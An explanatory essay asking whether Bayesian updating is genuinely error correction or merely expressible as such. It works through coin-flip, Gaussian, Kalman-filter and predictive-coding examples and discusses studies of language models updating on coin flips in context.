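# Is Bayesian belief updating error correction, or can it only be described that way?

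## One belief update written in two ways

Bayesian belief updating revises the probability of each hypothesis after a new observation, shifting probability toward the hypotheses under which that observation was more likely. Statisticians use it to estimate unknown quantities. Psychologists and neuroscientists use it to model how people perceive and learn, and machine-learning researchers have recently applied it to language models, which change their answers when a prompt contains examples.

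Many Bayesian updates can be written in two equivalent ways. The first is a correction, which compares the observation with what the old estimate predicted and moves the estimate part of the way toward the observation. The second is a sum, which adds the evidence to a running total without comparing it with anything. So when a researcher claims that a brain or a neural network "corrects its prediction errors", the claim may describe how the system works, or only the equation that the researcher chose.

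### Counting

Take a coin of unknown bias, and let θ stand for the probability that it lands heads. The prior is the belief about θ before a flip, and it spreads probability over every value from 0 to 1. The likelihood is the probability that each value of θ gives to the result; for a head, that is simply θ. The posterior is the belief after the flip. Bayes' rule connects them, with D for the observed data:

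p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) × p(θ) / p(D)

The term p(D) is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

Statisticians usually choose a Beta distribution for the prior, a curve set by two numbers, α and β. A larger α shifts the belief toward heads and a larger β toward tails, and the mean is α/(α + β). Beta(2,2) has the density 6θ(1 − θ), a gentle hump centred on 0.5. Someone who started with Beta(1,1), which favours no value of θ, and then saw one head and one tail would arrive at Beta(2,2).

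Now the coin lands heads. Prior times likelihood is 6θ(1 − θ) × θ, or 6θ²(1 − θ). The prior gave heads an overall probability of 0.5, and dividing by 0.5 gives 12θ²(1 − θ), which is the formula for Beta(3,2). *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) derives the general rule in the same way. After k heads in n flips, Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + k, β + n − k), so each head adds one to α and each tail adds one to β. The new mean is 3/(3 + 2), or 0.6, which is three heads out of five counts, four of which came from the prior.

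This is the additive form of the update. The numbers of heads and tails are a sufficient statistic, meaning they contain all the information the flips give about θ. They leave out the order of the flips and what anyone expected before each one.

### Correcting

For a coin, as Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, point out, the mean of the belief about θ is also the probability that the next flip will be heads. The prior mean of 0.5 is therefore a prediction. Write a head as 1 and a tail as 0. When the head arrives, the prediction error, observed minus predicted, is 1 − 0.5. Move one fifth of the way:

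0.5 + 1/5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

A tail would have given 0.5 + 1/5 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.4, which is two heads out of five. This way of writing the update is the error form, and the factor that multiplies the prediction error, here 1/5, is the gain.

The gain comes from the same counts. Let S = α + β be the total count before the flip and m the old mean, so that α = S × m. After an observation x (1 or 0), counting gives a new mean of (S × m + x)/(S + 1). Add m to the top line and take it away again, and the expression becomes

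m + (x − m)/(S + 1)

With S = 4 the gain is 1/5. It shrinks with every flip, because each flip adds one to the total, as three flips in a row show:

| Flip | Counts after the flip (heads, tails) | Mean by counting | Prediction error | Gain | Mean by correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 2, 2 | 2/4 = 0.500 | | | |
| head | 3, 2 | 3/5 = 0.600 | 1 − 0.500 = 0.500 | 1/5 | 0.600 |
| head | 4, 2 | 4/6 = 0.667 | 1 − 0.600 = 0.400 | 1/6 | 0.667 |
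| tail | 4, 3 | 4/7 = 0.571 | 0 − 0.667 = −0.667 | 1/7 | 0.571 |

The gain is also the ratio of two variances, which matters for theories of the brain. The variance of Beta(2,2) is 0.05, and the variance of a single flip with a predicted probability of 0.5 is 0.25, so their ratio is again 1/5. The sharper the belief about the coin, the smaller the gain. Researchers usually express sharpness as precision, the inverse of variance. One head raises the precision of the belief from 20 to 25.

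*Hierarchical Gaussian Filtering of Sufficient Statistic Time Series for Active Inference* (Mathys and Weber, 2020) proves the same result for the exponential family, a large class of probability distributions that includes the bell curve and the coin flip. With a suitable prior, exact Bayesian updating needs only two stored quantities: ν, the number of virtual earlier observations the prior represents, and ξ, their average. Each new observation raises ν by one and moves ξ toward the observation with a gain of 1/(ν + 1). The coin belief Beta(2,2) corresponds to ν = 4 and ξ = 0.5 if the formula treats the coin's log-odds as the unknown.

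Mathys and Weber note that the statisticians Diaconis and Ylvisaker published the same prior in 1979, but wrote the updates in a form that Mathys and Weber think obscures their meaning as weighted prediction errors. The 1979 version was no less correct, and whether this is the meaning of the updates or one reading of them is the question in dispute. Mathys and Weber's own proof starts with a sum. They add the new observation to the virtual old ones, then rearrange the total until a difference appears.

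### A prediction error and an error signal

Two clerks could track the coin on paper. The tallying clerk keeps columns for heads and tails, starts with two strokes in each, and adds a stroke after every flip. When someone wants an estimate, she divides the number of heads strokes by the total. The correcting clerk keeps the current estimate and the total count. After each flip, he subtracts the estimate from the result (1 for heads, 0 for tails), notes the difference in the margin, divides it by the new total, and adds the quotient to the estimate.

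Both clerks report 0.6 after the first head, and they will agree after every later flip. An observer can calculate a prediction error for either clerk from just the estimate and the result. From here on, "prediction error" means this quantity, whether or not the system itself calculates it.

Only the correcting clerk has an error signal, a variable inside the system that holds the prediction error and that the system uses to make its update. He writes the error, 0.5, in the margin and uses it to calculate his next estimate. If someone changed the note to 0.3 before the last step, he would arrive at 0.56. The tallying clerk has no such number on her paper to change. If she recorded the differences in a diary that she never consulted, the diary would match the prediction errors perfectly but would not be an error signal, because her estimates would be the same without it.

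### What is computed and how

The standard vocabulary for this kind of distinction comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (Marr, 1982), separates three levels at which one can understand an information-processing device and illustrates them with a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the register does and why. It adds, because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill, for instance that the order of the goods should not matter and that buying nothing should cost nothing. The level of representation and algorithm covers how it adds, say with Arabic numerals, from the right-hand digit, carrying when a sum exceeds 9. The hardware level covers what physically carries out the steps. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as a register with wires and transistors.

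Bayes' rule belongs to the computational level. Given a prior, a likelihood and an observation, exactly one posterior is correct, however it is calculated. The additive form and the error form, taken as procedures, belong to the algorithmic level, where Marr stressed that there is usually a wide choice, including the choice of representation. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals and 100101 in binary, and each notation makes some facts about the number easy to read off and others harder. Similarly, the tallying clerk can read off the number of heads but has to calculate the mean, while the correcting clerk can read off the mean but would have to calculate the number of heads.

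An equation in error form can describe either the posterior mean a system reaches or the steps it takes to get there. "The estimate moves by gain times prediction error" is true of both clerks as a claim about the result, but false of the tallying clerk as a claim about the steps. Researchers do not always make clear which claim they intend. Marr noted that different algorithms tend to fail in different ways under strain or when they lack critical information, so failures can help distinguish procedures that agree on every ordinary input.

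### Learning from context

Language models are a clear example of the problem. A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word, using many numbers called weights, which are set by training. Training uses a literal error signal. A program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, computes a loss from the mismatch and adjusts the weights to reduce it. After training, with the weights frozen, a model can still improve at a task from examples in its input, which is called in-context learning. Given the sentences "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continued "Marie Curie was" with "Polish" as its most probable word. No program computes a loss on those examples at run time, and no weight changes. Some researchers still describe this as Bayesian inference. *An Explanation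 of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanisms behind in-context learning as "still largely unknown".

Gupta and colleagues tested several open language models on the coin problem by putting a series of flips in the prompt and reading off the probability of heads. The models began with a bias toward heads, but their estimates then broadly followed the Bayesian posterior. Samanta and colleagues found less accurate updating when they tested seven open models of the 2024 generation on runs of 100 flips. The estimates usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Small models stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often moved too far toward 0 or 1.

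Neither experiment was designed to test whether anything inside a model subtracts a prediction from an observation. Gupta and colleagues do not claim the models are explicitly Bayesian, only that their predictions behave that way. They switched the coin's bias from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through 100 flips and found that the models' estimates fitted a forgetful version of counting, which multiplies the old counts by a factor γ slightly below one before adding the new flip. The fit was almost perfect in some cases. But this rule can also be written as error correction, with a gain of 1/(γS + 1) instead of 1/(S + 1). Both forms give the same estimates, so the fit supports them equally.

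### Three answers

The question is whether "the system corrects a prediction error" states a fact about the system or about the chosen equation. The equivalence that raises this question applies to much more than coins. *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (2026) describes a robot's belief updating both as message passing, in which parts of a model combine partial results from their neighbours, and as descent on prediction errors. It calls these "two equivalent perspectives on the same inference process".

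One view is that Bayesian updating is error correction. An *eLife* reviewer of Weber and colleagues' *The generalized Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* asked for more emphasis on the point that predictive coding and Bayesian filtering "are the same thing". Bayesian filtering is belief updating as observations arrive one after another, and predictive coding is the hypothesis that neural circuits send predictions in one direction and errors in the other. People who hold this view can point to proofs like Mathys and Weber's, in which the prediction error appears in exact inference without being assumed.

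Others see error correction as one of several ways to carry out Bayesian inference. *With or without you* (Aitchison and Lengyel, 2017) treats predictive coding and Bayesian inference as two theories that experiments can tell apart. *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference*, though it adopts the language of predictive coding, notes that other local message-passing schemes can also carry out Bayesian inference, particularly when the unknown is a category rather than a continuous quantity. On this view, a brain could be Bayesian in the way the tallying clerk is, and experiments would be needed to find out whether it is.

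The remaining view is that "prediction error" is a choice of description. Its defenders argue that if the additive form and the error form are the same function, calling the update a correction adds nothing to the facts. This argument is most persuasive when we can observe only a system's inputs and outputs, and harder to defend when we can also check whether the system computes an error internally.

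The answer matters because some theories tie learning, surprise, or feeling good and bad to prediction errors. The review *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals*, for instance, reports that researchers have used predictive coding to account for emotions and the sense of agency. Such theories need a criterion for when a system has a prediction error of its own, because an analyst can calculate one for anything that makes a prediction, including the tallying clerk.

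## The view that Bayesian updating is error correction

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and cyberneticist, held that the whole function of the brain is error correction. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who gave predictive coding its modern mathematics, the philosophers Jakob Hohwy and Andy Clark, and Mathys and Weber have developed this idea in Bayesian terms. In their account, the brain predicts its input and uses the errors in its predictions to revise its beliefs. The account rests partly on mathematical work showing that, for a wide range of models, exact Bayesian updating contains a prediction error. It also rests on a proposed mechanism, a network of simple units that reduces its own errors and, under suitable conditions, arrives at the posterior.

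### The Gaussian case

A coin flip has only two results, but quantities such as temperature and position vary continuously and are usually modeled with a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Suppose someone believes the temperature outside is about 10 degrees, with a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2 degrees). A thermometer whose noise has a variance of 2 reads 16 degrees.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each temperature s by the likelihood of a reading of 16 at that temperature. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the product is

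−(s − 10)²/(2 × 4) − (16 − s)²/(2 × 2)

The posterior is again a bell curve, so its mean lies at its peak, where the slope of this expression is zero. That happens when

(16 − s)/2 = (s − 10)/4

which gives s = 14. Each side of the equation is a difference divided by a variance. The left side measures how far a candidate temperature lies from the reading, and the right side how far it lies from the prior belief. The posterior mean is the temperature at which the two balance.

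The same steps work for any prior mean m, prior variance P, observation o and noise variance R:

new mean = m + P/(P + R) × (o − m)

In the example, the gain is 4/6, or 2/3, and the prediction error is 6, so the new mean is 10 + 2/3 × 6 = 14. The new variance is 4/3, smaller than the variance of either the prior or the thermometer. Adding up the evidence, with no subtraction, also gives a mean of 14, and the rival view starts from this fact.

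*Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives the prediction from which the error is measured. Before the reading arrives, the belief implies a bell curve for the reading, with mean m and variance P + R, here 10 and 6. The gain is therefore the share of this variance that comes from uncertainty about the temperature rather than from the thermometer. With a poor thermometer, of noise variance 40, the gain would be 1/11, and a reading of 16 would move the estimate only to about 10.5. *Perceptual multistability* (2025), a review of ambiguous perception in psychiatric disorders, states the rule in terms of precision. The reading has a precision of 0.5 and the prior 0.25, so the gain is again 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. This is why neuroscientists speak of "precision-weighted prediction errors".

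Updates that are not Bayesian can also be written as error correction. *Surprise Reduction and Nullification* studies a rule that weakens the prior by raising it to a power below one. If the power is 0.5, the prior variance effectively doubles, which raises the gain to 0.8 and the estimate to 14.8, while the prediction error stays at 6. The two updates differ in the size of the gain, which is why only the first is Bayesian, so the careful version of the view is that Bayesian updating is error correction with the correct gain.

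### Tracking a moving quantity

The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, extends the Gaussian update to quantities that change between observations. Engineers use it for navigation and tracking. It alternates between predicting and correcting. If the temperature drifts at random between readings, with a variance of 1 per interval, the prediction keeps the old mean and adds 1 to the variance. The correction then applies the update above, whose error term engineers call the innovation.

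Two more thermometer readings, 12 and 14, show the cycle:

| Predicted reading | Variance of the belief before the reading | Reading | Innovation | Gain | New estimate | New variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 0.667 | 14 | 1.33 |
| 14 | 2.33 | 12 | −2 | 0.538 | 12.92 | 1.08 |
| 12.92 | 2.08 | 14 | 1.08 | 0.509 | 13.47 | 1.02 |

The gain for the coin shrinks toward zero as flips accumulate, but here it settles at 0.5 because the drift adds uncertainty as fast as the readings remove it.

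The filter can also correct quantities that nobody measures. Suppose a filter tracks a car from noisy position readings and estimates both its position and its speed. If the car is further along the road than predicted, it has probably been going faster than the filter estimated, so the gain converts the position error into a correction to each estimate. The result is the exact posterior when the hidden quantities change by a linear rule, all the noise is Gaussian and the variances are known.

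An innovation is the part of an observation that earlier observations could not have predicted. Kailath (1968), in *An innovations approach to least-squares estimation*, derived linear filters by first "whitening" the data, turning them into a series of uncorrelated terms, and then solving the easier problem that remains. Whitening is causal, meaning that it uses only past data, and it is invertible. Anyone who has the starting belief, the variances and the innovations can therefore recover every reading in the table, as in 10 + 6 = 16 and 14 − 2 = 12.

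This is one of the better arguments for the error-correction view. At least when the problem is linear, a system could discard its observations and keep only the errors without losing any information, so the errors would be more than a by-product of the data.

### How far the result extends

Mathys and Weber extend the error form beyond bell curves to other distributions in the exponential family, with a gain of 1/(ν + 1) for a prior worth ν observations. Suppose someone's prior about the number of emails arriving per hour is worth four hours of observation at an average of 10. If 15 arrive in the next hour, the error is 5, the gain is 1/5 and the new average is 11. This is the exact Bayesian answer under the Poisson distribution, which is the standard model for such counts and belongs to the exponential family.

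*Automatic structured variational inference* (2020) presents an older theorem of Diaconis and Ylvisaker, in which the updated expectation is a weighted average of the prior expectation and the estimate from the data alone. For the thermometer, one third of 10 plus two thirds of 16 is 14. Any weighted average of two numbers can be rewritten as a correction that starts from one number and moves part of the way to the other. The theorem requires a conjugate prior, which keeps its mathematical form after the update, as the Beta distribution does for coin flips. It applies only to the expected values of the sufficient statistics. For the coin, the probability of heads moves by a simple weighted error, but its log-odds do not.

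Mathys and Weber add that their update is exact only if the source of the observations does not change. If it does, old observations become misleading, and a growing ν makes the system overconfident. For such cases they propose the hierarchical Gaussian filter, which estimates how changeable the environment is and adjusts the gain to match. In a simulated series of 300 observations with calm and volatile periods, the filter behaved as if it had never seen more than 12 earlier observations, and this number fell whenever the input became volatile. This version still corrects errors, but it only approximates Bayes' rule. *Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter* (2017) extends the Kalman filter to exponential-family observations by replacing the observation in the error term with its sufficient statistic. This is a natural way to define a filter for such data, but it does not by itself make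 the filter exact.

The innovations theorems of the 1970s apply most widely, because they do not require the hidden signal to be Gaussian. They concern a signal observed continuously through additive noise that is a Wiener process, the mathematical model of Brownian motion. At each instant, the innovation is the change in the observed record minus the change predicted from the best estimate of the signal. Kailath (1971), in *Some Extensions of the Innovations Theorem*, proved that the innovations also form a Wiener process, so what remains after subtracting the best prediction has no more pattern than the noise. His proof needs only that the expected absolute size of the signal, added up over time, is finite, whereas earlier proofs needed a finite total variance. Frost and Kailath (1971), in *An innovations approach to least-squares estimation*, showed that the estimation formulas for non-Gaussian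 signals closely resemble those of the linear case.

Fujisaki, Kallianpur and Kunita (1972), in *Stochastic differential equations for the non linear filtering problem*, gave the general equation. Let f be any function of the hidden state, such as the state itself, its square, or a variable that equals 1 when the state exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise. If the noise is independent of the signal and has unit variance,

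change in the estimate of f = expected drift of f + (covariance of f with the signal) × innovation

The covariance acts as the gain and measures how strongly f and the signal vary together under the current belief. Kallianpur, in *A General Stochastic Equation for the Non-Linear Filtering Problem*, later called this equation perhaps the most general of its kind for Wiener noise. Since f can be anything, every feature of the belief, not just its mean, responds to the same error.

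The equation is much harder to use than the Kalman filter. Each gain depends on the whole current belief, which usually can't be summarised by a finite list of numbers, so a real system could follow the equation only approximately. The argument that errors can replace the data is also weaker outside the linear case. The claim that the innovations alone carry all the information in the observations, known as the innovations conjecture, needs a separate proof there, and mathematicians have proved it only under further conditions.

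*The Bayesian Learning Rule* (Khan and Rue, 2021) connects Bayes' rule to the way engineers train neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly moves a set of numbers in the direction that most reduces a loss. Natural-gradient descent does the same for the parameters of a probability distribution, but measures each step by how much it changes the distribution, not the parameters. Khan and Rue's loss is lower the better a belief fits the prior and the data, and the more spread out it is. For models with conjugate priors from the exponential family, and for the Kalman filter, one natural-gradient step with a learning rate of 1 gives the exact posterior. With restricted distributions and cruder approximations, the same rule gives Newton's method, ordinary gradient descent and several standard algorithms for training neural networks. On this reading, training by reducing errors is approximate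 Bayesian inference.

The result supports the error-correction view less than it first appears to. Khan and Rue's rule sets the new parameters to (1 − ρ) times the old ones plus ρ times a contribution from the prior and the data, where ρ is the learning rate. When ρ is 1, the old parameters disappear, so the step leads to the posterior from any starting point. Khan and Rue describe what it computes as "a simple addition". The step closes the gap between a trial belief and the correct one, which is different from the gap between a predicted observation and an actual one.

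### Predictive coding

All these results concern what the posterior is, and predictive coding adds a claim about how a system could reach it. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2022), in *Predictive Coding*, review the theory and trace part of it to signal processing, where engineers compressed video by sending only the difference between each frame and a prediction of it. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow argued that neurons, which use a lot of energy, should likewise avoid sending what the receiver could already predict. In 1992 David Mumford proposed that each region of the cortex sends upward only the part of its input that doesn't match a template from a higher region. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a working model in 1999, and Friston later showed that the quantity their model reduced was the variational free energy, which statisticians already used for approximate Bayesian inference.

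The procedure needs value units, which hold estimates, and error units, which hold the differences between the estimates and what they should match. The thermometer example needs one value unit, which holds the estimate μ, and two error units, which hold the sensory error, 16 − μ, and the prior error, μ − 10.

Free energy measures how badly an approximate belief fits the model and the observation. It equals the divergence of that belief from the true posterior plus the surprise of the observation, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. The surprise does not depend on the approximate belief, so lowering the free energy can only bring the belief closer to the posterior. If both the prior and the noise are Gaussian and the network tracks a single best value, the free energy reduces, apart from constants, to

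½ × [(16 − μ)²/2 + (μ − 10)²/4]

This is half the sum of the squared errors, each weighted by its precision. Gradient descent moves μ in the direction that lowers this quantity, at a rate proportional to

(16 − μ)/2 − (μ − 10)/4

The sensory error pushes the estimate toward the reading, and the prior error pulls it back. The network starts at 10, where the prior error is zero, and in this illustration each step moves the estimate by two thirds of the net push:

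| Estimate | Sensory error | Prior error | Push from the sensory error | Pull from the prior error | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 13 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3.38 |
| 13.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 3.09 |
| 14 (settled) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The estimate halves its distance to 14 at every step. It ends there because the free energy is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of prior times likelihood, and so is lowest at the peak of the posterior. In the Gaussian case the free energy is bowl-shaped, with no other low point where the estimate could get stuck, and the peak of the posterior is also its mean. When the network settles, the errors are still 2 and 4, but the estimate stays at 14 because their weighted effects cancel.

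With a step size of 4/3 instead of 2/3, the estimate would have jumped from 10 to 14 in one step. The value 4/3 is the posterior variance, and the jump is the Kalman update. So the Kalman filter does in one calculation what predictive coding does through repeated steps. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, simulated a gradient-based predictive coding filter alongside the standard Kalman filter for 2,000 time steps. With five gradient steps per observation, the predictive coding estimates tracked the true values well, and with a large learning rate even two steps were often enough.

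One step in the derivation is disputed. Millidge and colleagues treat the approximate belief as a point with no spread. They drop the term for its entropy, a measure of spread, because they take the entropy of a point to be zero. Khan and Rue call the use of point beliefs in this setting "fundamentally flawed", because the entropy of a continuous distribution goes to minus infinity as the distribution narrows to a point, which makes the objective meaningless. Khan and Rue are right about the mathematics, but the update equations still hold, because an older derivation, which approximates the posterior by a bell curve around its peak, leads to the same equations.

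The full theory stacks many such networks. The value units at each level predict the activity of the level below, and that prediction serves as the lower level's prior. In the wiring Millidge and colleagues describe, the value unit at the same level excites an error unit and the prediction from above inhibits it, so the error unit's activity is the difference between them. Errors from the level below excite a value unit and the error at its own level inhibits it, which is the push and pull in the table. Only errors travel upward. Over a longer timescale, the same errors also change connection strengths, so that future predictions improve.

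Rao and Ballard used their model to explain why some neurons in the visual cortex respond to a short bar but stop responding when the bar extends beyond a certain length. In the model, the higher level predicts that a line continues, so a long bar leaves little error and a short bar leaves more. Hohwy, Andreas Roepstorff and Friston applied the theory to binocular rivalry, which occurs, for example, when one eye sees a house and the other a face. People see the two images in alternation instead of a blend. In the predictive coding account, the percept of a house explains only the house signal. The face signal remains as an unexplained error, which makes a switch to the face more likely.

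In a network wired this way, the prediction error is an error signal in the strict sense. If the sensory error unit in the example got stuck at zero, the estimate would stay at 10 whatever the thermometer showed. The *eLife* reviewer of *The generalized Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* who equated predictive coding with Bayesian filtering traces the claim to earlier work. Rao noted in 1999 that predictive coding and Kalman filtering were formally equivalent, and in 2009 Friston and Stefan Kiebel identified the Kalman filter as a special case of a more general filtering scheme, which they interpreted as predictive coding in the brain.

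That equivalence is between the results of the two procedures, not their steps, since an engineer can program a Kalman filter that never calculates an innovation. The mathematics also cannot settle whether the cortex contains error units, which only recordings from neurons could show.

### The part of the update that ignores the error

A Gaussian belief has a mean and a precision, and the error form gives only the mean. When the noise variance is fixed and known, the change in precision doesn't depend on the error. In the thermometer example, the precision rises from 0.25 to 0.75, giving a variance of 4/3, whether the reading is 10, exactly as predicted, or 1,000. Likewise, in the exponential-family result, ν rises by one whatever the error.

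Defenders of the view can answer that the models in which this happens are unusually simple, because those models assume the observer already knows how noisy the world is. Mathys and Weber's scheme also covers a bell curve whose variance is unknown. It tracks two averages, one of the observations and one of their squares, and corrects each with its own error. Suppose the prior is worth four observations with mean 10 and variance 4, so that the average square is 104. A reading of 16 has a square of 256. The errors are 6 and 152, the gain is 1/5, and the averages become 11.2 and 134.4. These imply a variance of 134.4 − 11.2², or about 9, which is more than twice the old value. A reading of 10 would have lowered the variance to 3.2. Error correction has therefore made the system less sure about what to expect after a surprising reading.

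*Closed-form predictive coding via hierarchical Gaussian filters* (Baskakovs, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026), which Mathys co-wrote, traces the difference to how the levels of a model connect. With value coupling, a higher level predicts the value of the level below, and the precision of its belief grows independently of the prediction error. With volatility coupling, a higher level estimates how quickly the level below is changing, and the squared errors raise or lower the precision. Classic predictive coding uses value coupling. The paper's networks calculate their estimates in one sweep, while standard predictive coding networks take perhaps 32 to 128 steps. On a benchmark of clothing images, the paper's networks learned in fewer passes through the data than networks trained by backpropagation, the standard method. But the main experiments did not use volatility coupling, so the precisions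 in those networks did not depend on the errors.

The equation of Fujisaki and colleagues supports a subtler reply. It implies that the expected value of every function of the hidden state moves with the prediction error, including the expected square. In the thermometer example the expected square starts at 10² + 4, or 104. It rises to 197.3 after a reading of 16 and falls to 101.3 after a reading of 10, so it depends on the error. The variance is this expected square minus the square of the mean. In the linear Gaussian case the error changes both terms by the same amount, so its effect on the variance cancels. The update is therefore entirely error-driven if the belief is described by its mean and expected square, but only the mean is error-driven if the belief is described by its mean and variance.

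That reply defends the claim, but it makes the presence of error correction depend on which summary of the belief one writes down. The stronger reply is that a system in a changing world needs to learn its own uncertainty from its errors. But a second reviewer of *The generalized Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* notes that each level of the model passes up the precision of its prediction along with the weighted error, and that other predictive coding schemes don't pass up the precision. So the model, which Mathys and Weber's group developed to make Bayesian updating look like error correction, needs something besides errors to set the gain.

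### Where predictive coding misses the posterior

Clark presented predictive coding as having a major virtue, that it makes Bayesian inference in the brain computationally feasible. Blokpoel, Kwisthout and van Rooij (2012), in *When Can Predictive Brains be Truly Bayesian?*, dispute this. The theory requires the system to find the most probable causes of its input at each level. For causal models of arbitrary structure, this is intractable even approximately, meaning that no known method can do it in a reasonable time as the models grow. Blokpoel and colleagues conclude that predictive coding is not Bayesian, or it is not feasible, or the brain's models of the world must be restricted in a way the theory has not specified.

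A slight change to the measurement problem shows how reducing errors can go wrong. Suppose an instrument measures the square of a hidden quantity, with a noise variance of 1, and the prior for the quantity has mean 1 and variance 4. The instrument reads 9. The posterior then has two peaks, one near 3 with about 82 per cent of the probability and one near −3 with the rest. A predictive coding network that starts at the prior mean of 1 settles near 3. If it starts at −1, perhaps because of an earlier input, it settles near −3, since every small move away from there increases the free energy. Either way, it finds only one of the two peaks. The posterior mean is about 1.9, which is a poor guess at the quantity, and the network never settles there.

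Larger models have more low points, and Blokpoel and colleagues warn that methods such as gradient descent can then stop arbitrarily far from the best answer. They adapt an example from earlier work on predictive coding, in which an observer sees a man pick up a scalpel and infers whether he is Dr Jekyll, who means to heal, or Mr Hyde, who means to hurt. A simple hierarchy links the person to an intention and the intention to a movement. But a realistic judgment may also depend on the place, the patient's health, the weather and the man's mood, all of which influence one another, and in general adding levels cannot break these dependencies into simple pieces.

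Blokpoel and colleagues also give the best reply to this objection. The world is probably not arbitrarily complex, and evolution may have given brains models with just enough structure for predictive coding to work. They accept that gradient methods and the Kalman filter may be both Bayesian and feasible for simple models, in which most variables are independent. The intractability also comes from the problem itself, so a brain that added up evidence without calculating any errors would face the same difficulty with an unrestricted model. The objection therefore does not favour addition over correction. But it does refute the unqualified claim that predictive coding and Bayesian inference are the same, because outside restricted models a network can finish reducing its errors and still end up with the wrong belief.

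Millidge's simulations include an example of this in a linear setting, where the ordinary Kalman filter is exact. He let the predictive coding filter learn parts of its model while it estimated the hidden states. When it learned how the hidden state changes over time and responds to control inputs, its estimates followed the true values closely. When it had to learn the matrix that converts hidden states into observations, starting from random values, the loss fell quickly to a minimum while the estimates drifted far from the truth. Doubling the hidden states and halving the matrix can predict the observations equally well, so an exact Bayesian who also had to learn the matrix could not have found the true values either, but its posterior would have stayed spread over the alternatives. The predictive coding filter settled on one of them, and its small errors did not show that others fit equally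 well.

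## The view that error correction is one method among several

The failures that Blokpoel and colleagues describe show that error correction can occur without Bayesian inference. Aitchison and Lengyel describe predictive coding as a motif, a recurring pattern of representation and calculation, which can serve several goals besides Bayesian inference. A system can also carry out Bayesian inference with other representations. They call the combination of predictive coding and Bayesian inference "Bayesian predictive coding".

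On this view, whether a system corrects errors depends on its algorithm, so researchers have to find out case by case. The same brain might correct errors in one circuit and add up evidence in another.

### The Gaussian update as a sum

In the thermometer example, the prior has a mean of 10 and a precision of 0.25, and the reading of 16 has a precision of 0.5. The error form takes the difference, 6, and multiplies it by 2/3. The additive form multiplies each value by its own precision and adds the results:

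10 × 0.25 + 16 × 0.5 = 10.5

It also adds the precisions, 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. Dividing 10.5 by 0.75 gives the same posterior mean, 14, and no step compares the reading with the predicted 10.

The reason this works is that Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of a Gaussian belief about the temperature s is

(precision × mean) × s − ½ × precision × s²

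The prior contributes 2.5s − 0.125s² and the reading 8s − 0.25s², and their sum, 10.5s − 0.375s², is the posterior. The coefficients of s and s² are the belief's natural parameters. Every distribution in the exponential family has one natural parameter for each sufficient statistic, and with a conjugate prior the evidence always adds to these parameters. For the coin they are the counts of heads and tails, each minus one, so the tallying clerk only has to add strokes.

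Khan and Rue pair the natural parameters with a second set, the expectation parameters, which for a Gaussian are the mean and the mean square. Either set determines the other, so they describe the same belief. However, updating adds to the natural parameters but shifts the mean by a weighted error. On Aitchison and Lengyel's view, which of these quantities a system stores is a fact about that system.

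The same reasoning applies to choosing between two hypotheses. Suppose a drawer holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads three times in four and one that lands heads once in four. Someone draws a coin and flips it. A head is three times as likely from the first kind, so it multiplies the odds on that kind by 3, and a tail divides them by 3. A head therefore adds about 1.1 to the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), and a tail subtracts the same amount.

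Two heads in a row raise the probability that the coin is of the first kind from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.9. The second step is smaller in probability, which a defender of error correction can attribute to a smaller prediction error and a smaller gain. In log-odds, both steps are 1.1, regardless of how strongly the flipper expected heads.

Simple addition requires the pieces of evidence to be independent once the hypothesis is fixed. If two people report the same reading of the same thermometer, adding both reports counts the evidence twice. The second report should add only what the first did not already imply, which is nothing if it is a copy. Calculating that contribution means predicting the second report from the first, much as Kailath's whitening does, so correlated evidence requires prediction even when the belief is a running total.

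### Schemes that infer without error units

Engineers sometimes run the Kalman filter in an information form, which does the whole of its work on natural parameters. It stores the precision and the product of precision and mean. For each thermometer reading it adds 0.5 to the precision and half the reading to the product. Between readings, when the temperature drifts with a variance of 1, it multiplies both totals by 1/(1 + precision). The drift makes old evidence worth less but leaves the mean where it was. The three readings from the Kalman filter example give:

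| Reading | Precision before | Product before | Precision after | Product after | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 10.5 | 14 |
| 12 | 0.429 | 6 | 0.929 | 12 | 12.92 |
| 14 | 0.481 | 6.22 | 0.981 | 13.22 | 13.47 |

The estimates match those of the ordinary filter, which calculated an innovation at every step. The information form also makes some tasks easier. When several thermometers report at once, each one's two numbers can be added to the totals in any order. If nothing is known about the temperature at the start, both totals can be set to zero, whereas the error form needs an initial estimate to correct. However, getting the estimate from the totals requires a division, which becomes a matrix inversion when there are many hidden quantities.

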